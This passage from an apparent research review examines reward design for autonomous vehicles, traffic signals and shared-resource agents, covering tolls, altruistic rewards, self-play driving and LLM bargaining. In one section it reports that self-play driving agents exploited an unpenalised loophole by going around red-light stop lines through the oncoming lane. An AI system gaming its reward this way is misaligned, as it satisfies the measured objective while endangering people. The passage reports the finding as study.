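In Provins, too, selfish AVs slowed HVs at every AV share that Psarou and colleagues tested. Giving the delay imposed on others a weight of 0.1 in the AVs' reward reduced this slowdown and made the AVs' own trips slightly shorter.

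### Why a larger weight made traffic worse

Raising the weight in Ingolstadt from 0.1 to 0.2 helped HVs by a further 0.1 points, but left AVs 1.3 points worse off and traffic as a whole 0.5 points worse off. Total travel time was then no better than with selfish AVs. AVs and traffic as a whole again did worse at a weight of 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at a weight of 1 in Provins.

This contradicts the simple theory, in which total travel time falls until the weight β reaches 1. The HVs had fixed habits, so they could not have undone the benefit by moving onto roads the AVs had left. Given those habits, the best routes for the AVs would have been an equilibrium at β = 1. The AVs therefore probably failed to learn those routes, although the study doesn't establish this, and the following explanations are conjecture.

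One possible cause is noise. The delay term adds up changes in more than a thousand trips, and removing one car can affect who catches a green light on the other side of town. If each of the other 1,034 trips changed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 second, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 32 seconds. That adds about 3 seconds of noise to the reward at a weight of 0.1 and 16 seconds at 0.5. The AV's own travel time might differ by only a few seconds between two routes, and the AV would struggle to detect that difference through the noise.

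Step size is another possible explanation. REINFORCE changes a policy in proportion to the reward, so a larger delay term also makes the steps larger unless the program rescales the rewards. Large steps can keep agents' route choices from settling, even when they are choosing between two identical roads.

An earlier experiment fits both explanations. Ramos and colleagues trained Q-learners with difference rewards, which correspond to β = 1, on 13 networks with up to 360,600 drivers. Average travel times came within about 0.05 per cent of the optimum. In that simulation, every driver was a learning agent, and fixed formulas determined the delay on each road, with no randomness from traffic lights. A weight of 1 can evidently work when the delay term is exact. Researchers could test this in Ingolstadt by averaging the delay term over several runs with different seeds, or by lowering the learning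 rate for large weights.

### Who would choose a social reward?

If social AVs arrive later than selfish ones, buyers have a reason to avoid them. In one run in Ingolstadt, Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward to a random 10 per cent of AVs, about 41 cars, and left the rest selfish. The social AVs' trips became 3.45 per cent shorter, compared with 3.78 per cent for the selfish AVs. The difference is about 4 seconds on a 20-minute trip. It is less than half the standard deviation, so the true difference could be larger or zero. The HVs' loss fell only from 1.66 to 1.60 per cent.

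The gap looks far larger in another run, which gave the social reward to the "most impactful" 10 per cent. Psarou and colleagues identified these cars by sampling 800,000 combinations of routes and measuring how much total travel time varied with each car's choice. The chosen AVs' trips became 0.18 per cent longer than before, while the selfish AVs' trips became 4.21 per cent shorter.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of how the cars were selected. Cars whose routes most affect the system may, for example, have longer trips or worse alternatives than the others, and might have gained little with any reward.

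The published averages suggest that the chosen group would have gained less than the other AVs even with a selfish reward. When all AVs were selfish, they gained 3.74 per cent on average. If the 90 per cent outside the chosen group gained 4.21 per cent in that case too, the chosen group must have lost about 0.5 per cent, which is worse than its result with the social reward. But the other AVs may have gained slightly less in that case, because no social AVs were making room for them. If that benefit was 0.16 points, as it was for HVs, the chosen group would have gained about 1 per cent with a selfish reward. The social reward would then account for only about 1 point of the 4.4-point gap between the chosen group and the other AVs. Comparing the same cars under both rewards would show how much of the gap the social reward caused.

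The selection was meant to save computing time. With about 414 AVs and 10,000 days, the full method needs 4.14 million extra runs. Giving the social reward only to the 40 per cent of AVs with the most impact needs about 2.46 million extra runs, including the 800,000 samples, and keeps 68 per cent of the benefit to HVs.

None of these runs tests the opposite case, in which all AVs are social and one manufacturer switches to a selfish reward. Researchers could retrain one AV with a selfish reward and measure its gain, much as Carissimo and colleagues did with learning rates.

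Human drivers who respond to the AVs could make partial adoption worse than none. Brown proved that this can happen in networks where some drivers count the full delay they cause and the rest are selfish. An example with invented numbers shows how. Half the vehicles are AVs, which can take a slow road that always takes 1.9 hours or a shared road that takes 2x hours, where x is the fraction of all vehicles using it. The other half have human drivers, who can take the shared road or a back road that always takes 1 hour. If everyone is selfish, the AVs take the shared road, the human drivers take the back road, and every trip takes an hour.

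Now the AVs' reward also includes the delay they cause others. With half of all traffic on the shared road, an AV's trip there takes 1 hour and adds a total of 1 hour to other people's trips. Those 2 hours exceed the 1.9 hours a trip takes on the slow road, so the AVs move there. HVs replace them on the shared road until it takes an hour again. The HVs' trips are no shorter than before, the AVs' trips are 54 minutes longer, and the average trip has risen to 1.45 hours.

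Brown showed that for linear delays on networks of this kind, the total delay can rise to at most 1.5 times the selfish level, with the worst case at an even split between the two types. This exceeds the factor of 4/3 by which selfishness itself can increase the total. With 60 per cent selfish traffic, as in Ingolstadt, the limit is 1.4.

These are worst cases, and they depend on which roads each group can use. Brown notes that adding altruists never increases total delay if all drivers can use all the roads between two places, as on Pigou's roads. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a limit for a similar setting, in which each player uses a single resource with linear delay. If a fraction α of players are altruists, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), which falls steadily from 4/3 with no altruists to 1 when every player is one. In *Altruism Improves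 Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024), Hill and Brown looked for the conditions under which altruists always reduce total delay.

Mixing selfish and altruistic drivers can also make the outcome harder to learn. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) points out that altruists can change whether there is an equilibrium in which each driver keeps to one route, and whether drivers converge to it. When all drivers are selfish, each switch to a route the driver prefers lowers Rosenthal's potential, and when all are fully social, it lowers total delay. In a mixed population, there may be no single quantity that every such switch lowers.

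### Tolls for selfish learners

A toll makes agents account for the delay they cause while leaving them self-interested. With the half-hour toll on Pigou's narrow road, each driver there spends 30 minutes travelling and pays the equivalent of another 30, so nobody is better off than before until the revenue is returned. If the authority divides it equally among all drivers, each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes and everyone gains.

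In *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, Ramos, Da Silva and colleagues (2020) added a toll to Q-learning that charges drivers for the delay they impose on others. They report a proof that the drivers converge to an equilibrium that is also the system optimum, and simulations in which congestion fell by an average of 9.1 per cent.

Each driver can calculate this toll without knowing what anyone else did. If the travel time on a road is f(x) = F + p·xᵏ, where F is the time on an empty road, the marginal-cost toll x · f′(x) equals k(f − F), which is the driver's own delay multiplied by k. With k = 4, a driver who takes 12 minutes on a road that takes 10 when empty has a toll equivalent to 8 minutes.

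This reward depends only on the agent's own travel time, yet it leads selfish agents to the optimum. A manufacturer could program it into a car without any toll authority, though it would still have an incentive to put its own customers' travel time first. The formula works only if the delay a driver experiences indicates the delay that driver causes. At the yield sign on the two-route network, it would penalize the waiting car instead of the car with priority, which causes the delay.

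Drivers pay after the trip because tolls based on the previous day's traffic can be badly wrong while drivers are still learning. In an example by Ramos and colleagues, all ten drivers take the narrow road one day and five take it the next. A toll based on the day before charges each of those five drivers 10 units, twice the delay each one causes. The disadvantage of paying afterwards is that drivers set out without knowing the price.

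The convergence proof in this earlier version of the work has a gap. The proof requires drivers to try every route infinitely often, but their chance of exploring shrinks by a constant factor every day. With a factor of 0.98, a driver would make only about 49 exploratory trips, even over infinitely many days. The simulations, in which the tolls brought average travel time to within about 0.05 per cent of the optimum, are better evidence.

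The size of the benefit depends heavily on the network. Eleven of the 13 networks in the earlier version are extensions of Braess's network, which researchers designed so that selfish route choices would slow traffic. On one of them, tolls cut average travel time by a third. In Sioux Falls, where selfish Q-learners were already close to the optimum, tolls cut it by less than 1 per cent. An average such as 9.1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the benefit in any particular city.

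### Drivers who value time differently

A toll that makes one driver change route may mean nothing to a richer one. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, gave each driver a number η between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the driver cares about money rather than time. A trip that takes f and costs a toll τ then feels like (1 − η)f + ητ. They set the toll at

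τ = f + (marginal cost)/η

Substituting this into the first formula gives f plus the marginal cost for any η, so every driver ranks the routes in the same socially desirable way. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, with payments measured in minutes, a driver with η = 0.5 pays 90 on the narrow road and 60 on the wide one. A driver with η = 0.25, who cares less about money, pays 150 and 60.

The authority can return some of the revenue in equal shares to all drivers with the same origin and destination. Because the refund doesn't depend on the route, it doesn't affect which one a driver chooses. In simulations where drivers' preferences varied widely, average travel time was 0.2 to 0.4 per cent above the optimum, compared with about 2 per cent for tolls that ignored those differences.

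Drivers pay less if they exaggerate how much they care about money, so every 100 days the system compares each driver's choices with their reported preference and fines those whose choices don't match. Misreporting raised average travel time by less than 1 per cent in the simulations, and the fines removed the effect.

The check can still miss some liars. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, both roads are equally good for an honest driver. A driver with η = 0.25 who reports 0.5 pays only 90 on the narrow road and prefers it every day. This looks consistent with the reported preference, so the driver escapes the fine as long as the two roads remain equally good for an honest driver.

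An authority can also pay drivers to take the slower route, which may be easier to introduce where tolls are unpopular or illegal. In *Dynamic Incentives for Efficient Traffic Management*, Pardo-González, Vosough and colleagues simulated this in SUMO for 1,100 trips in central Helsinki. A learning program chose which route, if any, to subsidise for each driver. With an unlimited budget, total travel time was 23 per cent below SUMO's approximation of user equilibrium. With a budget worth 6.3 per cent of total travel time, the reduction was 10 per cent. The simulated drivers always accepted the offer, but real drivers might not.

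### Searching for the right incentive

The methods so far calculate the delay from a formula or measure it in a simulation. A planner can instead search directly for the tolls that work best. Mguni and colleagues do this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated agents learn under one set of tolls until their behaviour settles. The outer loop measures the resulting traffic and chooses the next set using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials.

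On Braess's network, the search put a toll on the extra link. In one version, which is easy to solve by hand, travel times at the optimum are 1.5 on "up" and "down" and 1 on "cross", and any toll above 0.5 on the link keeps everyone off it. On a simplified map of part of London with 8 junctions and 13 roads, the search took 150 rounds to find tolls on three roads that clearly improved the agents' total return.

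The planner in these traffic experiments aimed for equal flows on selected roads, which is not always efficient. If the wide road on Pigou's network takes an hour and a half, the average trip is shortest when a quarter of the drivers use that road. With equal flows, half would use it, and the average trip would take an hour, the same as without tolls.

Waiting for the agents to settle after every change to the incentives is slow. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead update the incentives after each learning step. Their program calculates how a small change in an incentive would alter the agents' next policies and how those policies would affect the common good.

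Yang and colleagues tested their method on a game in which agents earn 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if others pull a lever and lose 1 point each. The program learned to give the lever-pullers slightly more than 1 point and the other agents nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the planner's role succeeded in only one of eight runs. It evaluated each reward by the results of the current round, although the agents' behaviour changed only after many rounds. The method was not tested on traffic, and it needs access to the agents' internal parameters or a good imitation of them.

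A city would have neither for private cars, and it wouldn't know exactly what their owners want. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) addresses the second problem, but only for games with a simple mathematical structure. Its planner estimates the agents' preferences from their behaviour while adjusting the incentives, and occasionally makes random changes to learn more. Over time, its average shortfall compared with a planner who knew the preferences from the start shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the agents already play a Nash equilibrium, which independent learners on a road may take years to reach.

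## Do the results hold for other driving tasks and other shared resources?

Drivers who merge or cross want the same few metres of road at the same moment, and if neither gives way, they crash. An agent rewarded for its own outcome therefore bears part of the harm it causes, unlike on a congested route, where the extra delay falls on other drivers. This should make it easier for selfish agents to cooperate when merging or crossing. The first experiments suggested the opposite, but at least some of their agents had had little training.

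### Merging and crossing in 2021

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a motorway with four AVs, 20 HVs and a car on a ramp that had to join them. No vehicle could stop, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the ramp. Each AV's reward had two parts:

(own performance) · cos φ + (others' performance) · sin φ

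The angle φ is 0 for a purely selfish AV and 90 degrees for a purely altruistic one. The second part included a bonus when the car on the ramp merged successfully, and this bonus influenced training roughly ten times as much as the other terms.

When all the AVs were selfish, human-driven cars failed to merge in most episodes. A merging car that was itself an AV took more risks, but still failed more than a third of the time. Toghi and colleagues also compared a single altruistic AV with a whole group of them:

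| | Merge failed | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altruistic AV | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All AVs altruistic | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

AVs that get a large bonus for letting a car in predictably learn to let it in. The more informative result is that a lone altruistic AV fails to help, because the gap it opens is little use if the vehicles around it don't cooperate. The first manufacturer to sell altruistic cars would therefore slow its customers down and achieve almost nothing.

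The failure rates are for difficult merges, because Toghi and colleagues excluded starting positions that made merging trivially easy or impossible. Their AVs also shared observations by radio, which goes beyond reward design. The best angle lay between the extremes, so complete altruism was not ideal even in this task.

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), every vehicle learned. One version rewarded each vehicle for its own progress, and another for the average reward of the vehicles near it. A third mixed the two, and the program adjusted the mix during training to raise the total reward of the population. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations:

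| Task | Vehicles at the start | Own reward | Neighbours' reward | Adjusted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| Car park | 10 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

When the reward was the average over all vehicles, no vehicle reached its destination in any task. An agent couldn't learn from that average how its own driving affected it, which is probably also why the altruistic AVs in Csömör failed.

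The mixed reward helped most at the intersection, where selfish vehicles rushed into the middle and blocked each other. Concern for neighbours may explain only about half of that gain, because 70.2 per cent of vehicles still got through when the weight on neighbours varied from agent to agent but averaged zero. At the roundabout, the gain from the mixed reward was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. The mixed reward did best on crashes in all five tasks, but Peng and colleagues report crashes only on a relative scale.

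The agents trained for about 55 hours of simulated traffic, or roughly 2,000 hours of driving summed across vehicles. Some of the selfish agents' failures may have come from too little training.

### Selfish drivers with thousands of years of practice

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents in Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator without human driving data. The agents learned by self-play, in which every vehicle uses the same policy, so an agent's partners improve as it does. Up to 150 vehicles shared each simulated map, and the agents accumulated 9,500 years of driving in under ten days.

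Each agent's reward covered only its own driving. An agent gained reward by reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and lost reward by colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and braking or accelerating too sharply. The program varied the weights of these terms at random, so some agents drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic.

The agents learned to cooperate even though this reward does not count delay to others. One might have thought this impossible after the 2021 experiments. The agents took turns where two lanes merged, negotiated junctions without signals and cleared occasional gridlocks. In simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The agents probably cooperated because forcing their way in risked the collision penalty, while waiting forever would have forfeited the reward for arriving.

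Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, examined more closely which reward terms matter. They trained a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a collision penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1 that differs between agents.

At least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1 in 49 per cent of collisions, whereas this would be true of only 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Both vehicles had weights below 0.1 in 8 per cent of collisions, but in only 1 per cent of all pairs. The collision penalty therefore contributes to cooperation, and a careful driver can only partly make up for a careless one.

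Sisask and colleagues did not reward agents for yielding or penalise them for crossing the line where a side road meets a main road. They set up 63 encounters in which two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. No vehicles collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the line from the agents changed who yielded in only one encounter.

This kind of encounter resembles the game of Chicken, and the agents reliably found one of its two equilibria. The reward did not favour the equilibrium that traffic law prescribes over the other.

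The reward penalised agents for hitting pedestrians but not for making them wait, and the agents' driving reflected this. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the vehicle avoided cutting in front in 85 per cent of cases, usually by passing behind. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, it stopped in only 39 per cent of cases.

Penalties for specific conduct also left loopholes. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that in 16 per cent of them the vehicle had driven around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which their simulator did not penalise. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and performed much worse on standard tests, so some of these failings might disappear with more training. But the reward would still give a larger network no incentive to avoid the oncoming lane. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026)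 uses a reward like GIGAFLOW's that also penalises driving against the lane direction.

### Cooperation among copies

Self-play tests whether agents can cooperate with themselves. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, separated this from cooperation with people. Their reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They tested the trained policy among copies of itself and among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving:

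| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions in human traffic | At-fault collisions in human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Reward and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The second version first fitted a model to half an hour of human driving, then penalised the learning policy for straying from that model. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that driving has several equilibria and that self-play may not find the one people use. The human data help to select that equilibrium, which makes this method a remedy for case B games.

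The replayed vehicles can't brake or swerve, so part of the difference between the two kinds of traffic is unavoidable. The at-fault rate partly corrects for this. Using the human data also raised the share of vehicles leaving the road in human traffic from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that drivers trained by self-play adapt too closely to their training partners. On 1,000 difficult scenarios, their self-play driver scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself and 38.8 among replayed human drivers, a drop of 35 per cent. But the score of a rule-based planner that had never trained with either kind of traffic also fell, by 29 per cent, from 29.1 to 20.6. Most of the self-play driver's drop may therefore be due to replayed traffic being harder to drive in.

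Good scores on standard driving tests are weak evidence of cooperation. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions does very well on a widely used benchmark. In *DriveZero* (2026), cars trained among up to ten copies of themselves did not consistently outperform cars trained only among recorded and rule-following vehicles.

### Language models that bargain past the equilibrium

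Self-play agents learn from millions of encounters, whereas the two language models in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues had only their instructions and five rounds to divide the road between AVs and HVs. The rules are simple enough that one can calculate an equilibrium for agents that want as much road as possible.

In each round, the same agent announces its claim first, and the other responds after seeing it. Each round of delay reduces the value of the final share by 10 per cent. If the claims still add up to more than the whole road after round 5, each class gets a share in proportion to its density.

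In round 5, the second agent should accept any offer that at least matches its density share, because it would get that share by refusing. In round 4, it should accept 90 per cent of that share, because waiting another round would reduce what it gets by 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, it should accept 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of its density share in round 1, and the first agent should claim the rest. At equilibrium, the agents therefore agree immediately and use the whole road.

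In practice, such agents usually failed to agree, and bargaining lasted 3.77 rounds on average. In one negotiation, AVs had a normalised density of 0.7 and HVs 0.2, so without agreement they would get 78 and 22 per cent of the road. The AV agent opened by claiming 85 per cent, almost exactly the equilibrium claim. The HV agent rejected the remaining 15 per cent and asked for 30. By round 5 the AV agent had come down to 65 per cent, which left 35 for the HVs, but the HV agent now demanded 50. They never agreed, so the HVs got 22 per cent.

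When the agents did agree, their deals were closer to the equilibrium. These deals used 96 per cent of the road on average. AVs received 4.6 percentage points more than their density share when they were the minority and 9.1 points less when they were the majority. The equilibrium has the same pattern if each agent goes first half the time, because going first is worth more against a larger opponent.

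The agreement rate was 83.7 per cent when only the AV agent was instructed to be fair, and 54.8 per cent when only the HV agent was. Removing background facts about traffic from the prompt raised the second rate to 70.4 per cent. The HV agent had used one of those facts, that human drivers need larger safety distances, to justify larger claims.

The experiment used one small model and three trials for each combination of densities and instructions. It shows that the model bargains poorly when told to be selfish, but not how agents that learn from rewards would bargain.

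### Altruists whom selfish drivers cancel out

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, calculated what altruistic AVs could achieve where a motorway entrance lies just before an exit. Drivers going straight on in the outer lane can stay there, among cars joining and leaving, or move to the inner lane and disturb the traffic there. In the cases they studied, selfish drivers move to the inner lane too often.

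They fitted a formula for the cost of each choice to 415 SUMO simulations of human-driven traffic. Its predictions of the share of drivers who stayed had an average error of 1.0 to 1.6 per cent in further simulations. They then added centrally controlled AVs that choose lanes to minimise total delay, while human drivers respond selfishly.

In their example, AVs did not change total delay until they made up about 60 per cent of the through traffic in the outer lane. Delay then fell to its minimum at about 70 per cent and stayed there.

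A simple version of the example shows why. Suppose 60 per cent of these drivers stay in the outer lane at the selfish equilibrium, while 70 per cent would be best. If 30 per cent of the vehicles are AVs and all of them stay, the lane becomes less attractive to human drivers, who move out until the total is back at 60 per cent. Once AVs exceed 60 per cent, no human drivers remain in the lane to cancel their effect. In the model, total delay rises with the square of the distance from the optimum, so 65 per cent AVs, which halves that distance, achieves three quarters of the possible saving.

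This is a case C game, and the result is less encouraging than the one in Ingolstadt, where the human drivers had fixed habits and could not respond. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit came even later when AVs and human drivers differed in how altruistic they were, with delay beginning to fall at about 75 per cent AVs. Their model suits flowing traffic better than queues, and its AVs follow a calculated plan instead of learning one.

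### Signals that count the next junction's queue

A traffic light can also be a learning agent, with green time as the resource it allocates. If its reward is minus the length of the queue at its own junction, it can earn a high reward by sending cars onto a road that is already full, which lengthens the queue at the next junction. A better reward, taken from queueing theory, is based on the difference between the queue a car leaves and the queue it joins, which traffic engineers call pressure.

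In *Max pressure control of a network of signalized intersections* (2013), Pravin Varaiya analysed a pressure-based rule for traffic signals. At each step, a junction gives green to the combination of movements with the greatest total pressure, weighted by how many cars each movement can discharge. Varaiya proved that if any signal plan can keep the queues in a network from growing without limit, this rule can too. The rule doesn't require information about how much traffic will arrive. The proof assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues.

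The reason a local rule works for the whole network is that it reduces the sum of the squares of all the queues. If one car moves from a queue of a cars to a queue of b cars, the sum changes by

(a − 1)² + (b + 1)² − a² − b² = −2(a − b) + 2

Suppose a junction can release one car, either from a queue of ten into a queue of nine or from a queue of six onto an empty road. A signal that served the longest queue would choose the first, which leaves the sum of squared queue lengths unchanged. The second reduces it by 10. Each signal can calculate this using only the roads that meet at its junction, so it can reduce the network's total without knowing what happens elsewhere. Rosenthal's potential works similarly for drivers choosing routes, but a low sum of squares means short queues, whereas drivers can lower Rosenthal's potential while total delay rises.

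*PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a reward. A deep Q-network controls each signal, and its reward is the negative of the absolute value of the junction's pressure, calculated from how full the roads are. In simulations of main roads, some with real traffic data, average travel times were shorter than with fixed timings or the original max-pressure rule.

Varaiya's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to these learning signals, because minimising the size of the pressure is a different goal from serving the movements with the most pressure. A junction with 20 cars waiting on each side gets the same reward as an empty one, because both have zero pressure.

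In *Toward A Thousand Lights* (2020), several of the same researchers applied a pressure reward to 2,510 signals in a simulation of Manhattan, with all the signals sharing one network. Ault and Sharon's *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) tested several methods on more realistic junctions. It found that earlier methods were sensitive to the layout of junctions and to what the sensors could detect, and that separate deep Q-learners often did better. Even when theory supplies a good reward, what agents learn from it still needs to be tested.

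Choosing such a reward is also simpler for traffic signals, because one city usually owns them all and no junction has customers who would prefer a more selfish reward.

### When overuse outlasts the day

Commuters have the same road on Tuesday however badly they choose on Monday. Fish, groundwater and pasture recover less readily, because what one user takes today also reduces what is available tomorrow.

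In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that gathered apples on a shared grid. Each agent had its own deep Q-network and received a reward for each apple it gathered. New apples grew faster where more apples were left nearby, and none grew in a patch that the agents had stripped bare. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for a while.

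Early in training the agents moved almost at random, and the apples lasted. As the agents got better at gathering, they exhausted the supply and everyone's total fell. Similarly, better learners on Braess's network reach its inefficient equilibrium more reliably.

Later, the agents learned to use the beam against each other. This left fewer agents gathering at any time, so the apples recovered. Agents could also exclude others from patches that were easy to defend, which preserved the apples but made the rewards less equal. This is better for the group than depletion, but it relies on force, and agents that lose access to a patch may be no better off.

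An example with invented numbers shows why excluding others helps. Suppose an apple left on the tree produces 0.2 new apples in every later round, and agents discount each round by γ = 0.95. Those future apples are worth

0.2 · (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.2 · 19 = 3.8

A single owner would leave the apple, because leaving it yields future apples worth 3.8, while picking it yields only 1. If several agents share the future apples equally, each gets 3.8 divided by the number of agents. With three agents, each gets 1.27, so leaving the apple is still better. With four, each gets 0.95, so picking it is better. Removing one of four agents is therefore enough to make leaving the apple the better choice for the other three.

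This calculation overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that nobody else picks the apple in the meantime. Impatience can also cause depletion without any conflict of interest. With γ = 0.8, the future apples are worth only 0.8, so even a single owner would pick.

Delay also makes the harm harder to learn. A commuter who chooses a congested road finds out on the same trip, but a harvester is rewarded immediately and sees the loss many rounds later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's choices. Exploration is also riskier, because a few trials of overharvesting can destroy a patch permanently. A marginal cost reward would address the conflict of interest, but measuring it would require simulating the resource's whole future without one agent, rather than a single day without one car.

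Another approach keeps the rewards selfish but changes how agents learn. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues altered the learning rule so that each agent favours actions that help others when the interaction has gone well for itself so far. They report more cooperation than with standard methods in several social dilemmas, including a later version of the apple game. Each agent needs an estimate of how well the others are doing, which a driver in anonymous traffic would rarely have.

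### What the successful tasks had in common

Selfish rewards worked best where an agent immediately bore part of the harm it caused. Drivers in self-play avoided collisions, which harmed them too, but often left pedestrians waiting, which did the drivers no harm. Congestion falls in between, because drivers immediately experience the delay on their road but not the delay they cause others. The harm that harvesters cause comes late and affects everyone.

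Having more than one equilibrium also helped, provided at least one was good. At a junction, for example, two cars can settle on either one going first. Selfish drivers at the motorway ramp have only one equilibrium, and altruistic AVs could not improve on it until they were a clear majority. Agents must also be able to learn to reach the good equilibrium. Agents that repeatedly harvest a shared resource could in principle sustain restraint by punishing those who take too much, but Perolat's agents still went through a long period of depletion.

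The third advantage was that the agents were similar. Vehicles that share a policy also share its conventions, so each can rely on the other to brake. This advantage may not last on real roads, where a person or another company's software may be driving the other car. The collision rates that Cornelisse and colleagues measured in human traffic suggest that some of it disappears.

These patterns come from comparing different experiments, and self-play driving at junctions has all three features at once. Researchers could separate the features' effects by changing one at a time, for example by training each manufacturer's vehicles with a separate network while keeping the roads and rewards the same, or by applying the collision penalty only after a long delay. If the vehicles still gave way to each other, the changed feature would matter less than it appears to.
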